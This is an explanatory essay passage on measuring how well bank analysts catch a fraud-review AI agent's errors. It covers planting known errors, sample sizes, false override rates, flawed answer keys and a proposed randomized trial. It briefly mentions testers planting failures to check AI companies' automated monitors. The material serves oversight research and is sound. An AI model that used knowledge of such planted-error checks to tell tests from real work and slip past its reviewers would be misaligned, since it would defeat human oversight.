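Airports already test their security staff this way. Screeners rarely see a real weapon, so software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots each one. The tests also give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

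*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents at the companies that develop them. It notes that American clinical laboratories must similarly process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Outside testers have planted failures to test the AI companies' automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

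A bank could start with a closed case where it is certain what happened. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified version and introducing one known error. In a fraud report, the error might be a wrong time zone, a search of the wrong account, a missing purchase or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. The bank should report the catch rate separately for each type of error, because analysts might spot most wrong time zones but almost no omissions.

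The test software must stop the analyst's decision from affecting a real customer. Analysts also can't phone the customer about a case that ended months ago, so if the bank wanted to test interviews too, a colleague would have to play the customer.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. For a catch rate *d* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence, the number needed is about

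*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

If analysts catch about half the errors, measuring their catch rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 planted cases. If the bank relied on the agent's natural errors instead, and the agent erred in 2% of cases, the bank would have to audit about 4,800 cases in full to find 96 errors. At 30 minutes per case, the audits would take 2,400 hours.

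A team of 50 analysts who each got one planted case per shift would reach 96 planted cases in two days. This would measure the team's catch rate, with a somewhat wider margin of error if analysts differed a lot in skill. Measuring Ruth's own rate as precisely would take about five months at one planted case per shift.

The bank also needs to know how often analysts reverse correct recommendations. An airport screener who stopped every bag would catch every weapon, so *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* treats false alarms separately from hits. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected an AI's correct advice more often than they followed its incorrect advice.

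A bank has to measure the false override rate much more precisely than the catch rate. If an agent errs in 2% of cases and analysts catch half its errors, review adds more errors than it removes when analysts reverse more than about 1% of correct recommendations. Every false override is among the few cases in which the analyst disagreed with the agent, so the bank can audit only those cases. Missed errors are harder to find because they are among the many cases in which the two agreed.

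Tests with planted errors will probably overstate how well analysts catch real ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. About a third of the planted airport images looked unrealistic to the screeners who rated them, and a clumsy error planted in a fraud report could be just as obvious. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep analysts alert. If the agent errs in 2% of cases, Ruth gets an average of 1.6 wrong recommendations per shift, and one planted case raises this to 2.6.

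This last effect could be large in experiments that plant many errors. In the mammography experiment described earlier, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Radiologists who rarely saw a wrong suggestion might have been misled even more often.

### When nobody learns the right answer

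All these measurements require the bank to know which recommendations were wrong, but fraud labels often arrive late or not at all, and the bank rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. If it counts every unchallenged block as correct, it will overestimate the accuracy of both the agent and the analysts who approved the blocks.

Errors in the answer key can also make reviewers look worse than they are. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's wrong readings of medical images. The rate was 15.6% with the dataset's original labels. It fell to 11.4% after 23 ambiguous images out of 50 were removed, and to 7.8% after faulty labels on the rest were corrected. Half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from ambiguous images and faulty labels.

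A bank should plant errors only in cases with reliable answers, such as a payment that the cardholder confirmed in person. But these cases are probably clearer than the average alert, so the bank should describe the result as a catch rate for clear cases. For ambiguous cases, two investigators could judge the full file separately, and the bank could report how often they disagreed instead of treating one of them as right.

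The bank could estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by releasing a small random sample of payments it would normally refuse and waiting several months for disputes. At the online merchant, 42% of the orders that analysts refused in the test were fraudulent. Using the merchant's costs for each type of error, releasing 100 such orders of $100 each would cost about $12,600 in fraud but save about $4,600 in wrong refusals, a net cost of roughly $8,000. That might be reasonable for low-value card payments, but it would be wrong to risk a customer's life savings this way. For large transfers, the bank would have to contact the customer and check the explanation instead.

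### The missing trial

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Testing working analysts matters because *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions were also experts, so a bank can't assume that its analysts are immune to this bias.

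The missing trial would randomly assign each analyst's cases to three conditions:

- the transaction and account data alone
- the same data with the agent's evidence but no verdict
- the same data with the agent's evidence and its verdict

The cases would come in random order and contain a realistic share of fraud, such as the 15% in the merchant's review band. The agent would investigate every case, including those in the first condition, so that researchers could compare all three conditions on the cases it got wrong and see how well it would have done alone. The results should include the cost of each kind of mistake as well as accuracy.

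A trial of AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used a similar design. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned doctors to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. Each doctor also decided one randomly chosen case without advice, which provided a baseline for judging the advice. Doctors chose the best treatment in 47.1% of these unaided cases.

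A fraud trial would need about 97 agent errors per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%, before allowing for differences between analysts. If the agent errs in 5% of cases, the trial would need 1,940 cases per condition. If a case takes 30 minutes with data alone and 5.25 minutes with the agent's evidence, a team of 50 analysts could finish in less than four shifts each. The trial could begin with closed cases, but would need a second stage with live ones so that analysts could phone customers.

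The first view, that an analyst should decide every case, would gain support if analysts with the agent's evidence made fewer costly mistakes than the agent alone, both in cases it approved and in cases it refused. The live stage would show how much of the improvement came from speaking to customers. If analysts did best without seeing the agent's verdict, the bank should still let them decide every case but hide the verdict until they had recorded their own.

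The second view, that people should see only unsettled cases, would gain support if analysts improved the agent's decisions in cases it had marked as doubtful but not in the rest. The agent would have to mark these cases before anyone knew the outcomes. If many of its costly errors were in cases it considered clear, and analysts caught them, this would count strongly against this view.

The third view, that approval doesn't settle responsibility, is partly a moral claim that no trial can prove. But the researchers could also randomly vary the caseload between 40 and 80 cases a day. If the same analysts caught 60% of errors at 40 cases and 30% at 80, the bank's staffing decision would have caused many of the missed errors. If a few analysts missed most of the errors their colleagues caught under the same conditions, it would be fairer to hold those analysts responsible.
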